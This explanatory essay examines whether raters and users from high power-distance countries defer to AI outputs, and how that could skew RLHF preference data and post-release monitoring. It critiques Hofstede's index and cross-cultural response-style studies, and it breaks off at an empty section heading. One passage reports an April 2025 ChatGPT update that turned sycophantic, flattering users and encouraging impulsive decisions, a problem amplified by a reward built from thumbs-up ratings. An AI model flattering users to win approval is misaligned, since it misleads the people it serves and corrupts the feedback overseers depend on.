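# Power distance and deference to AI among raters and users: effects on preference data and monitoring

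## How human judgements reach an AI system, and the claim about hierarchy

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next words in a very large body of human writing. After this stage, a model tends to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including false and offensive ones. Developers therefore have people judge the model's answers, then train it further to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the people who give feedback are raters, whom a company pays or recruits to compare, score, label or edit AI outputs. Others are ordinary users, who click a button under an answer, complain, or tell the chatbot that it has made a mistake.

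Much of what developers learn from raters and users comes from their objections, and people may differ in how readily they object. Power distance is the extent to which less powerful people expect and accept an unequal distribution of power. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on it in his Power Distance Index. If people in high-scoring countries extend an acceptance of hierarchy to AI systems, they may let more wrong answers pass, and developers could mistake their silence for approval.

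### Five ways to report one error

A rater or user can object to a wrong answer in several ways, and each leaves a different record. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, presents about 40,000 comparisons of AI answers along with the instructions to raters. One example in the instructions concerns who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. Spain beat England in Berlin on 14 July. One AI answer gets the place and date right but names England as the winner. Another names Spain but gives the wrong city and is a day out. Raters should prefer the second answer, although it contains two mistakes and the first only one, because the user asked who won.

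Most RLHF relies on raters choosing between two answers, and the records of these choices are called preference data. NVIDIA's raters marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other and justified the choice in a sentence or two. A comparison can hide an error. If both answers had wrongly named England, a choice between them would not have recorded the mistake. Raters could have objected only by picking a further option, that neither response is valid, and the researchers removed every item on which even one rater had picked it.

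When scoring, raters judge one answer at a time. On NVIDIA's five-point scale for correctness, the England answer would probably earn a 2, which means mostly wrong with some correct elements. The rater would also tick a box for incorrect information. Raters could check facts with a search engine but not with a chatbot. A rater who does not follow football would have to look up the result, and nothing in the answer would prompt them to.

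Some raters write criticism or edit answers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) split this work between separate groups in *HelpSteer3*, a companion dataset. The first group wrote comments of 50 to 250 words on each answer. Each comment opened with a fixed phrase that rated the answer as not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. The second group used those comments to rewrite answers. The editors never received answers that most raters had called perfectly helpful, so the England answer would be corrected only if enough of the first group had objected to it.

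Users of a finished product have quicker ways to give feedback, such as a thumbs-down, which takes one click and usually comes without a reason. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a faulty update to ChatGPT, describes this signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5, chats may enter training when a user reports feedback through the thumbs or feedback buttons, or otherwise agrees to share them.

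The last form is correction in conversation, in which the user types that Spain won and the chatbot usually revises its answer. This may be the most natural way to object, but it produces no rating. A developer who wants to count such corrections has to search the text of the chats it has permission to read.

Users sometimes act as raters. ChatGPT sometimes has ordinary users pick the better of two answers, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that these choices are used to train a later reward model. Still, a paid rater is told to look for faults, while a user who objects does so without being asked or paid.

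### From choices to a trained system

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the basic procedure in four steps:

1. Raters rank different outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harmlessness.
2. Where several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their judgements, for instance by majority.
3. The developer uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer and expresses the prediction as a score.
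4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers use a reward model because human rating is slow and expensive. Once trained, it can score any number of answers that no person has read, so a modest number of raters can influence a model's behaviour in a very large number of conversations. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have published about their training, reports that OpenAI used about 40 raters for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. For each prompt, a rater scored between four and nine answers from 1 to 7 and then ranked them. OpenAI broke every ranking into pairs, so nine answers yielded up to 36 comparisons. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, leave out the reward model and train the language model directly on the same preference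 data.

The second step determines which objections survive. For the comparisons, Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per item, kept the three that agreed most closely, and averaged them. Suppose five raters see the two football answers. Four do not check the result and slightly prefer the England answer for its wording, while the fifth looks it up and marks the Spain answer as much better. The rule drops the fifth judgement, and the item enters the data as a slight preference for the wrong answer. The rule has a reasonable purpose. In early feedback for the companion dataset, Wang and colleagues found that a lone rater who marked an answer down while four others called it perfect tended to be mistaken. But because the rule selects judgements only by how closely they agree, it cannot distinguish a careless rater from the only one who checked.

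Requesters, the companies or researchers who commission rating work and set its rules, also check the raters. Coyne describes two common checks: comparing a rater's labels with "gold" labels written by the designers, and measuring how far raters agree with one another. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT raters partly by how far they agreed with its researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better. Coyne also argues that developers seldom settle what raters are for. A rater might be there to apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, to supply independent evidence, or to represent the public with some authority of their own. Designers may overrule a rater who disagrees with them in the first role, but in the other two the disagreement gives them a reason to reconsider.

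Developers now use human preference data alongside other kinds of feedback. Chalkidis notes a growing use of feedback generated by AI models, which follow principles the developer has written. For mathematics and some programming tasks, software can check the answer. But developers still pay human workers. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour).

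### What developers watch around a release

Developers also monitor user signals to detect problems with a model. OpenAI's account of its faulty update describes this in unusual detail. Before a full release, the company gives the new model to a small share of users and compares it with the old one on thumbs up and down, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. It keeps monitoring similar signals after release.

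In April 2025, an update to the GPT-4o model made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The small-scale test had looked good because users liked the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. After the rollout finished on a Friday, the company spent two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and on Monday it began a full rollback.

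The update included a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had likely amplified the problem. The same ratings can therefore be used to train a model and then to help decide whether the training went well.

### Who the raters are and where they work

Most raters work for an outsourcing firm or find tasks on an online platform, often with further companies between them and the developer. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, cite a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million data workers worldwide. That figure covers everyone who labels, transcribes or moderates material, so people who compare chatbot answers are only part of it. Workers often do not know what their work is for or which company will use it. Du and Okolo describe Kenyan workers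 on the platform Remotasks who did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, a large supplier of training data to technology companies.

So much of this work is sent abroad mainly because of cost. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a broad consensus among researchers that AI production draws on global inequality to obtain cheaper but sufficiently qualified labour, for example in India. The tasks need only a computer and an internet connection. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025), based on surveys and interviews with workers and firms on three continents, also cites language and local circumstances. French technology companies send work to Madagascar, a former colony where about a quarter of the population speaks French. In Venezuela, a severe economic and political crisis pushed many people towards online platforms that pay for remote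 work. Kenya has become another centre. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes how outsourcing firms there handle photo tagging, text review and video annotation for companies such as Meta and Google.

Some raters work in rich countries. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites workers at GlobalLogic in the United States who were improving Google's Gemini models, and others at Covalen in Dublin who provide AI training services for Meta. According to media reports that SOMO cites, some of the GlobalLogic workers lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions, so speaking up can be risky in a rich country too. Where raters were based also varied between developers early on. By Chalkidis's account, 53% of the InstructGPT raters were in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States, while Anthropic's raters for a comparable project in the same year were all in the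 United States. Developers have since disclosed much less about who their raters are.

NVIDIA is an exception, and its figures suggest that the mix of countries depends heavily on the task. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions contributed to the comparisons. For general questions, 57% of them were in the United States and 17% in Britain. For programming, the American share fell to 25%, with 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. For questions in languages other than English, the largest group, 13%, was in China. Pay may contribute to such patterns. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) reports that companies reserve some of the best-paid tasks for workers who speak particular languages and live in particular countries, above all in North America.

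Differences between these groups are hard to attribute to culture. The multilingual raters gave more hedged judgements than the others, but they also worked for a different vendor. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained raters differently, or that the multilingual questions may have been easier and the answers closer in quality.

Raters who judge answers in other languages often have to explain their judgements in English. *HelpSteer3* required this of all its raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which had raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, required the same so that the vendor's managers could audit quality across all regions. A Brazilian rater who thinks a Portuguese answer is wrong has to defend that view in a second language, to a manager who may be checking her work.

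### The claim in five premises

The claim that hierarchy distorts feedback is a chain of separate statements, any of which could be false while the others are true.

1. People from high power-distance countries accept hierarchy more, as individuals. The premise has to hold for the particular people who rate or use AI systems, and not only for national averages.
2. They treat the AI, or whoever supplies it, as the higher party. For a user this might be the chatbot or the company behind it. For a paid rater it might be the requester.
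3. They therefore challenge wrong outputs less. Of two people who both suspect that Spain won, the one from the high power-distance country more often lets the England answer stand.
4. The missing challenges change preference data and the models trained on it.
5. They also lower complaint rates, so monitoring underestimates failures.

Premises 4 and 5 both depend on premise 3 but not on each other. Users in some countries might complain less while the preference data stays sound, for instance because paid raters check facts carefully wherever they live.

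Premise 3 is about deference, which means accepting an output or instruction because of the standing of its source. Overreliance is broader and means accepting a wrong AI output for any reason. A rater who approves the England answer because she is in a hurry, or has never watched a football match, overrelies on the AI without deferring to anyone. In the data, her judgement looks the same as that of a rater who knew the answer was wrong but approved it out of deference.

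Most of the evidence concerns single premises, not the whole chain. A survey of attitudes to authority bears on premise 1, and an experiment on whether people catch a chatbot's mistakes bears on premise 3, but neither study tests the inference from one to the other.

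## Power distance: what the index measures and what it says about one person

The main support for premise 1, about individuals' acceptance of hierarchy, is Hofstede's ranking of countries. The ranking is based largely on three questions that IBM employees answered about their bosses. How much we can infer from it about one rater or user depends on what the employees were asked and how much people within a country differ.

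### What power distance is and is not

Hofstede's definition combines expecting inequality with accepting it. The two often go together, but a clerk may expect her manager to decide everything alone and still think it wrong. Premise 1 depends on acceptance, because someone who expects a domineering boss but resents him may be willing to contradict a chatbot.

Collectivism is related to power distance but distinct from it. In a collectivist society, people belong from birth to close groups that protect them in return for loyalty, while in an individualist one they look after themselves and their immediate family. A collectivist might avoid contradicting a colleague of equal rank to keep the peace, whereas power distance concerns people of unequal rank. The two often occur together. Güss and Tuason (2021), in *Individualism and Egalitarianism Can Kill*, report a correlation of −0.55 between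 individualism and power distance across countries, which weakens to −0.36 after adjustment for national wealth. Exceptions include France, which scores high on both individualism (71) and power distance (68), and Costa Rica, which scores low on both (15 and 35). But a researcher who compares only the United States and China cannot tell whether individualism or power distance explains a difference between them, because the countries differ widely on both.

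Uncertainty avoidance is discomfort with unclear or unpredictable situations. A rater who dislikes ambiguity may follow the guidelines to the letter, whoever wrote them, and might check more facts than her colleagues. Conformity means going along with a group, which may consist entirely of equals. Politeness concerns how people phrase an objection. A very polite rater can write that the author "may perhaps wish to look again at who won Euro 2024" and still prefer the answer that names Spain. Her choice counts as much as any other in the preference data, but a developer who trains on her written comment might think her objection is minor.

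### How Hofstede built the index

Hofstede drew on surveys of IBM staff between 1967 and 1973, with more than 116,000 respondents in 72 countries. The survey's original purpose was not the study of culture, as Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture*, point out. He took three questions from it for power distance:

- How often, in your experience, are employees afraid to express disagreement with their managers? Answers run from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom).
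- Which of four kinds of manager does your own boss most resemble?
- Which of the four would you prefer to work under?

An autocratic manager decides quickly and alone, and expects staff to carry out the decision. A paternalistic manager also decides alone but explains the reasons. A consultative manager asks staff for their views before deciding. A participative manager puts the problem to the whole group and looks for a consensus.

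Golea and Balogh (2015), in *An Analysis of Organisational Culture Dimensions Within the Hospitality Industry*, give the formula that turns the answers into a score:

PDI = 135 − 25c + b − a

Here a is the percentage of employees who would prefer a consultative boss, b is the percentage who describe their boss as autocratic or paternalistic, and c is the average answer to the question about fear. The constant puts most countries' scores between 0 and 100. The percentages go in as whole numbers. Golea and Balogh entered them as fractions when they scored the staff of one hotel, and got 83. The correct score is 164, which is far above any country's.

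Suppose that in one country the average answer about fear is 3.6, 35% of employees have an autocratic or paternalistic boss, and 40% would like a consultative one. The score is 135 − 90 + 35 − 40 = 40, the same as that of the United States. In a second country the figures are 2.8, 55% and 43%, and the score is 135 − 70 + 55 − 43 = 77, the same as India's. More than half of the gap between the two scores comes from the question about fear.

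Only the question about the preferred boss asks what respondents want. The other two ask how much fear they have noticed among employees and what their manager is like. A country could therefore score high because its managers are harsh, even if their staff don't accept the harshness. This is a serious gap for premise 1, because a harsh manager isn't present when an employee uses a chatbot at home.

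Güss and Tuason list Hofstede's scores for most countries with many AI raters or users. This section gives the power distance and individualism scores for eight of them.

| Country | Power distance | Individualism |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 94 | 32 |
| Venezuela | 81 | 12 |
| China | 80 | 20 |
| India | 77 | 48 |
| Brazil | 69 | 38 |
| United States | 40 | 91 |
| Britain | 35 | 89 |
| Germany | 35 | 67 |

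Some of the scores in use come from later surveys, not from IBM. Austria has the lowest score, 11, and Malaysia and Slovakia have the highest, 104, which Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* reduces to 100 for researchers who want a round maximum. Kenya and Egypt, where many raters work, have no separate scores because Hofstede combined the East African countries into one score and the Arab countries into another. Applying the index to a Kenyan rater therefore means starting with an average for several countries.

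### Later measures

Researchers on the GLOBE project, which the American management scholar Robert House conceived in 1990, surveyed about 17,000 managers in 951 organisations and 62 societies. To separate what people see around them from what they want, they asked how things are in the respondent's society (practices) and how they should be (values), for power distance and each of the other dimensions. The average for power distance practices was 5.17 on a scale from 1 to 7. If a society scores high on practices and low on values, its people live with steep hierarchies they do not approve of, and premise 1 would be wrong about them.

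Taras and Steel (2009), in *Beyond Hofstede*, doubt that GLOBE fully separates practices from values. They argue that many of the questions about practices ask for the respondent's impression of prevailing norms, so the answers still do not describe behaviour. GLOBE's respondents were also all managers, although power distance is about people with less power.

Neither Hofstede's index nor GLOBE's scores individuals, but other researchers have written questionnaires that do. The best known is CVSCALE, which the marketing researchers Boonghee Yoo and Naveen Donthu developed from Hofstede's dimensions. Respondents rate how far they agree with general statements, such as that people in lower positions should not disagree with the decisions of people in higher ones. This comes much closer to what premise 1 requires, since it measures the respondent's own view and does not depend on having a particular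 boss. However, people who tend to agree with statements will look deferential whatever they think of authority.

Scoring individuals also changes what the researcher is studying. Taras and colleagues argue that values form a culture only if a group shares them, and that without a known group the researcher is probably measuring personality. This matters to anyone who wants to generalize a result from one group of Indian raters to other people in India, though it may not matter to a developer who only wants to know whether a rater will object.

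### Criticisms of the index and Hofstede's replies

The IBM answers are more than fifty years old. Hofstede thought this mattered little because he believed that people acquire their basic values by about age ten and that national cultures hardly change. Taras and Steel quote his prediction that national cultures would not change substantially before 2100. They also point out that he surveyed part of his sample twice, about six years apart, and found a worldwide shift on some questions. Their earlier analysis of 35 years of studies found that power distance was falling worldwide, especially in places that had gone through economic and political upheaval, such as China and the former Soviet republics.

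Power distance seems to have fallen more in some countries than in others. This matters because the index is only good for comparing countries, and an equal fall would have left their ranking intact. Yi (2026), in *Re-Examining The Validity of Hofstede's Power Distance Dimension*, gave 1,238 employees in Mexico, France, Britain and New Zealand a new questionnaire with ten questions each on individual, family, organisational and societal relations. The countries still differed, but by less than Hofstede's ranking suggests. Because the questions were new, some of the apparent narrowing may come from the questionnaire rather than from changes in the countries.

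A second complaint is that one American company cannot represent 72 nations. IBM's staff were mostly well-paid, highly educated men in office jobs. Hofstede answered that the similarity of the staff made the comparison fairer. If a Brazilian and a German do similar work for the same employer, their jobs and education cannot explain why their answers differ, so nationality becomes a more likely explanation. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison between Brazilian and German IBM employees, but it does not show that the difference is equally large between Brazilian and German students, or between people who label data at home for a few dollars an hour.

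Three questions are also very few. Researchers often judge a scale by Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far its questions vary together, and usually look for at least 0.70. Hofstede's original three questions had an alpha of 0.84 across countries. But he later revised the questionnaire several times, and the current version, from 2013, performs badly. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, used its four power distance questions in a survey of 22,863 people in 57 countries and found an alpha of −0.71. A negative value means countries with high scores on some questions tended to have low scores on others. The resulting country scores correlated at only 0.17 with Hofstede's.

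Hofstede had already replied to similar findings about an earlier version. He argued that the scale must be reliable because the validity of its country scores was well established. He also said the critics' samples may have been poorly matched. Gerlach and Eriksson checked this by repeating the analysis on 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28, and alpha was still negative, at −0.34.

These results do not refute the old scores, which came from different questions. The 2013 version still includes a question about how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, or students their teacher. It is the only item about keeping quiet, so it matters more for the claim about AI, and the answers correlated at only 0.14 with Hofstede's scores. The highest correlation, 0.54, was for a question about whether organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses. The respondents were mostly students,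 with an average age of 25, and are probably more like today's raters than IBM's staff of 1970 were.

Another doubt about the index is that it may partly reflect national wealth. According to Taras and Steel, Hofstede reported correlations of up to 0.85 between his dimensions and country characteristics such as wealth and inequality. He treated wealth as one of the predictors of a country's power distance. Much of the later research instead presents wealth as a result of culture, which his critics dispute. Taras and colleagues summarise the opposite view, that money and security make people less dependent on others and so less concerned with pleasing the powerful. If this view is right, a country's score may go out of date as its people grow richer.

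Two papers cast doubt on defending the index as a useful predictor of behaviour. *Claiming Too Much, Delivering Too Little* (McSweeney, Brown and Iliopoulou, 2016) tested two of Hofstede's predictions about industrial conflict, including that smaller power distance goes with a consensus that makes disruptive conflict less likely. Neither prediction matched the record of labour disputes. Strikes also depend on unions and labour law, so this result is only distantly related to whether a rater lets an error pass, but it weakens the case for using a national score in place of a measurement of what people do. *Examining the impact of Culture's Consequences* (Taras, Kirkman and Steel, 2010) found a similar limit across three decades of research, with cultural values related most strongly to emotions, then to attitudes, and less strongly to behaviour.

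### From a country's average to one person

Even a perfect index would describe only countries. Inferring a person's trait from their country's average is the ecological fallacy. Hofstede repeatedly warned against applying his national scores to individuals, but many who cite him have ignored the warning.

Taras and Steel think researchers have become too afraid of this error, which in its classic form means assuming that a relationship between groups also holds between individuals. They argue that group-level and individual-level analyses usually give similar results, and that the fallacy is one of several threats to validity. If users in high-scoring countries sent fewer complaints on average, for example, it would be fair on their view to suspect, though not to conclude, that deferential individuals complain less. But their argument is about relationships between variables, so it doesn't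 show that a national average is a good guess about one rater. That depends on how widely people in the country vary.

People in the same country vary a great deal in their values. Taras and colleagues combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and sorted the samples into 32 countries and regions. Across Hofstede's four original dimensions, only about 16 to 21% of the variation in values lay between countries, and the rest lay within them. For power distance, seven broad occupational groups accounted for roughly half of the variation, much more than country did. Education and decade of birth accounted for nearly as much as country, with far fewer categories.

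These figures probably overstate how well country and occupation predict one person's values, because each data point in the analysis was a sample average, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. For individual answers, Taras and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the IBM data in which country explained 1 to 7% of the variation, and Hofstede's own figure of 4.2%. Those shares may be too low, because one answer to one question is a noisy measure of a person's values. The true share for individuals probably lies between the two sets of figures.

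Suppose two countries' averages on a power distance scale differ by 0.4 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely people spread around their country's average. If countries account for 4.2% of the variation, this is about the gap between a fairly high-scoring country and a fairly low-scoring one. If one person is picked at random from each country, and scores in both follow bell-shaped distributions of equal width, the difference between the two people has an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The probability that the person from the higher-scoring country has the higher score is Φ(0.4/1.41), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 61%, compared with 50% if the countries had the same average.

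With the larger shares from the 558 studies, the same two countries would be 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations apart. The person from the higher-scoring country would then score higher in 73 to 77% of pairs, so a guess based on country would still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

Developers, however, train on many raters together, and small differences between averages matter more in groups. If a developer drew 100 people at random from each of the two countries in the first example, the group from the higher-scoring country would have the higher average more than 99% of the time. The relative gap also grows at the extremes. The score exceeded by the most deferential 10% of people in the lower-scoring country is exceeded by 19% in the higher-scoring one. If only very deferential people let a known error stand, a modest difference in averages could nearly double their number. The ecological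 fallacy is a reason not to treat an Indian rater's approval as less sincere because she is Indian, but it is not a reason to dismiss the claim about AI feedback, which is about groups.

### What this allows one to say about recruited raters

The calculation for groups assumes random draws from the population, but nobody recruits raters that way. Raters are often younger, more educated and more used to computers than other people in their country. These differences probably lower their power distance, since Taras and colleagues summarise earlier research as associating education and modernisation with lower scores. Occupation may matter even more. By the reasoning of Taras and colleagues, a lawyer in Shanghai may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Manhattan than to those of a builder a few streets away. The same could be true of the programmers in India, Egypt and the United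 States who compared code for NVIDIA.

It is harder to say whether recruitment also narrows the gap between countries. If it lowers power distance by the same amount everywhere, Indian and American raters will both score lower, but the gap between them will stay the same. The gap narrows if raters in high-scoring countries are more unusual for their country than raters elsewhere. That seems plausible where few people have fluent English and a good computer, but less so in Venezuela, where the economic crisis pushed many people into online work. Recruitment can even reverse the national ranking, as researchers have found in the scores of some student samples.

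Premise 1 is therefore reasonable as a statement about averages. Large, unselected groups from the Philippines and Britain would probably differ in how they regard authority, in the direction Hofstede reported, though perhaps by less than his scores imply. For a particular pool of raters, the premise is a guess until someone measures their attitudes. A developer could do so with a few CVSCALE statements at sign-up, and the country on a rater's contract is a poor substitute for this. Even a high personal score would show only how a rater thinks people should behave towards their superiors, and she may not regard a chatbot as a superior.

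## Agreement and scale use in surveys across countries

The tendency to agree with any statement can make people look deferential in questionnaires about authority. Researchers who have compared answering habits across dozens of countries agree that countries differ, but not on whether power distance explains the difference. If people in high power-distance countries do agree more often on questionnaires, they may also agree more often with a chatbot.

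### Habits of answering and how to measure them

A response style is a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way regardless of the question. Most research uses Likert scales, on which people mark how far they agree with a statement, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, and disacquiescence is the habit of disagreeing with them. Extreme responding means choosing the end points of the scale, and midpoint responding means choosing the middle.

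These habits could also affect ratings of AI. On NVIDIA's five-point scale for correctness, an extreme responder would give mostly 1s and 5s, and a midpoint responder mostly 3s. The closest equivalent to acquiescence would be a habit of giving high marks, though the match isn't exact because raters have no statement to agree with.

Extreme answers can also come from knowledge. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2022) describes a study in which students who had learned more about differences between Australian and Chinese employees gave more extreme answers about how typical behaviours were of each country. Harzing thinks this was probably because they were more confident. A rater who knows football might likewise give the England answer a 1 because she is sure it is wrong.

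Acquiescence is hard to measure because agreement can be sincere. Someone who agrees with ten statements in favour of strict bosses may simply like strict bosses. Researchers therefore use balanced items, half of which (the reversed items) express the opposite view. For example, a questionnaire might have 16 statements in eight opposed pairs, such as "staff should carry out orders they think mistaken" and "staff should refuse orders they think mistaken". The acquiescence score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of statements. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no lean towards agreeing or disagreeing. Someone with a consistent view, for or against strict bosses, agrees with eight statements and disagrees with eight, so they score 0. Someone who agrees with 11 and disagrees with 5 scores (11 − 5)/16 = 0.375.

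This simple version fails if there are more statements of one kind than the other. With 12 statements for strict bosses and 4 against, a consistent supporter would score (12 − 4)/16 = 0.5 without any habit of agreeing. Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009), in *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, avoid this by calculating the balance separately for each kind of statement and averaging the two. The supporter then scores 1 for the first kind and −1 for the second, which average to 0.

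Another method is to count the pairs in which a person agrees with both statements. The respondent with 11 agreements must have done this in at least three pairs, but she could have done it in five if she rejected both statements in two other pairs. Her balance score is 0.375 either way, so the two methods can rank the same people differently.

In their literature review *Response Styles in Survey Research*, Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas (2013) point out that reversed items are often hard to write, and that people may answer them oddly because they interpret them differently. A respondent who overlooks the word "not" will seem to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Most questionnaires have no balanced set of items. Researchers who use these questionnaires usually average a person's answers across unrelated topics, reasoning that few people sincerely favour everything.

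### Two studies with opposite results

Johnson, Kulesa, Cho and Shavitt (2005) analysed the answers of about 18,000 employees in 19 countries. They measured extreme responding by how often people chose the end points of the scale. They measured acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, by counting double agreements, which they could do in only ten of the countries. After adjusting for differences between individuals, they found that higher power distance was associated with more extreme responding but less acquiescence.

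Harzing's 2006 study of 26 countries reached the opposite conclusion about acquiescence. People in countries with higher power distance agreed more, and they also used the "strongly agree" end of the scale more.

In a third comparison, Van Dijk and colleagues calculated how average response styles correlated with Hofstede's scores. They used eight questionnaires that the International Social Survey Programme ran between 1987 and 1998, each in 9 to 31 countries. The figures in the last column are the medians across the eight questionnaires.

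| Country trait and response style | Johnson and colleagues (2005) | Harzing (2006) | Van Dijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance and acquiescence | Negative | Positive | 0.25 |
| Individualism and acquiescence | Negative | Negative | −0.55 |
| Uncertainty avoidance and acquiescence | Negative | Positive | 0.37 |
| Power distance and extreme responding | Positive | Positive, for strong agreement | 0.06 |

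The three studies agree only on individualism, finding that people in collectivist countries acquiesce more. Van Dijk and colleagues regard their result for power distance as weak support.

The link between power distance and extreme responding looks even weaker. It almost disappears in their data, where uncertainty avoidance has a correlation of 0.64 with extreme responding, perhaps because people who dislike ambiguity prefer a clear yes or no. A doctoral thesis, *Cross-Cultural Differences in Response Styles*, also found that power distance did not account for national differences in extreme responding.

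### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. A later paper, *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009), explains that Harzing's group measured acquiescence in two rounds of surveys as the share of questions a person answered positively, with no reversed questions. The surveys asked students how important they considered features of an ideal job, such as high earnings, friendly colleagues and security. A student who marked all three as important counted as more acquiescent, although she may well have wanted all three. If people in poorer countries care more about pay and security, this method will make them look more acquiescent than they are. Counting double agreements largely avoids the problem. But Van Dijk and colleagues also used reversed items and still found a weak positive correlation, so the measure can't fully explain the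 disagreement.

Ten countries is also a very small sample. If the true correlation between power distance and acquiescence were 0.25, a random sample of ten countries would show a negative correlation about a quarter of the time, and a sample of 26 countries about one time in nine. Surveying more employees in each country would help little, because power distance varies only between countries. Still, Johnson and colleagues found a statistically significant negative relationship, which would happen by chance much more rarely, so the small number of countries is probably not the full explanation either.

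The respondents differed too. Johnson and colleagues studied employees, while the two survey rounds in the 2009 paper used business students. Harzing and colleagues suggest that students in developing countries may be more Westernised than other people there. If so, using students would make differences between countries look smaller but would not obviously reverse them.

A more promising explanation is the overlap between power distance and collectivism. Because people in collectivist countries agree more, power distance could correlate with acquiescence without contributing anything itself. Güss and Tuason's correlation of −0.55 between power distance and individualism makes a rough check possible. The partial correlation estimates what remains between power distance and acquiescence among countries with equal individualism:

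(0.25 − 0.55 × 0.55) / (1 − 0.55²) ≈ −0.08

Adjusting for individualism turns the weak positive correlation into a very slight negative one. The exact figure means little because the inputs come from different sets of countries. But two researchers could find links in opposite directions in the same data if only one of them made this adjustment.

National wealth raises the same difficulty. Van Dijk and colleagues found a correlation of −0.48 between affluence and acquiescence, nearly twice as strong as the one for power distance. Johnson and colleagues also found more acquiescence in countries with a lower national product. The choice of index also matters. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that Harzing's results sometimes changed direction or lost significance when she used the GLOBE project's scores instead of Hofstede's.

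### Evidence from larger surveys

Smith (2004) compared seven published surveys, each covering at least 34 nations. None had reversed items, so he estimated a nation's acquiescence from its average answers across unrelated questions. Six of the seven estimates agreed well, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, although the surveys had used different questions and respondents. This is good evidence that nations differ consistently in whatever these averages measure. Collectivist behaviour and a preference for avoiding uncertainty predicted the differences, but power distance did not.

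GLOBE's survey of how other people in one's society behave was the exception among the seven. Harzing and colleagues suspect the wording of the scales was responsible. Some GLOBE questions asked respondents to place their society between two opposed words, such as "tough" and "tender", so people who tend to agree with any statement had no statement to agree with. The GLOBE scores that were consistent with other surveys came at least partly from agree-or-disagree questions.

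*Cross-cultural application of a practice-oriented acquiescence measure* (Krautz and Hoffmann, 2019) provides the best evidence that power distance plays a role in acquiescence. Krautz and Hoffmann analysed the answers of 236,089 consumers in 30 countries and tested all six of Hofstede's current dimensions together. Power distance best explained the national differences in acquiescence, especially in combination with high uncertainty avoidance. Because individualism was one of the six dimensions, this result is harder to attribute to collectivism. However, their measure was new and designed for short commercial questionnaires, and 30 countries are not many for separating the effects of six overlapping dimensions.

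*Individual, situational, and cultural correlates of acquiescent responding* (2019) bears more directly on premise 1 because it considers deference itself. It uses World Values Survey interviews with 90,347 people in 60 countries. Acquiescence was considerably higher in countries with stronger norms of deference. Within countries, individuals who valued conformity and tradition also acquiesced more.

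The same paper proposes that acquiescence has two sources, a deferential way of communicating and limited capacity to process the question. The second has nothing to do with hierarchy, since someone who is tired or confused by a statement may agree because that takes less effort than working out an objection. Consistent with this, older and less educated people acquiesced more, and Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite experiments in which acquiescence rose with mental load. Many AI raters are young and educated, so they should acquiesce less than the average person in their country. Long shifts and difficult tasks could make them acquiesce more, in California as much as in Kenya.

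Some large studies find other explanations for the national differences. Rammstedt, Danner and Bosnjak (2017), in *Acquiescence response styles*, analysed almost 40,000 people in 20 European countries and attributed 15% of the variation in acquiescence to national differences in corruption and collectivism. Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*, found more acquiescence in countries with lower human development (a correlation of −0.55) and less democracy (−0.63 on one index). They suggest high answers could be a form of compliance. In an undemocratic country, people may comply out of sensible caution towards a stranger with a questionnaire, and not necessarily out of respect for authority.

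Fischer and colleagues also estimated how much acquiescence affects national averages. If the effect were strong, countries where people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content should score high on measures as different as anxiety and commitment to one's employer. They compared 18 such measures, including four earlier indicators of acquiescence, and the average correlation between them was only 0.096. This is much lower than most of the correlations Smith found, perhaps because his surveys covered more similar topics and partly reflected real values. Fischer and colleagues concluded that acquiescence has a small but systematic effect on national averages.

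### Japan, China and India

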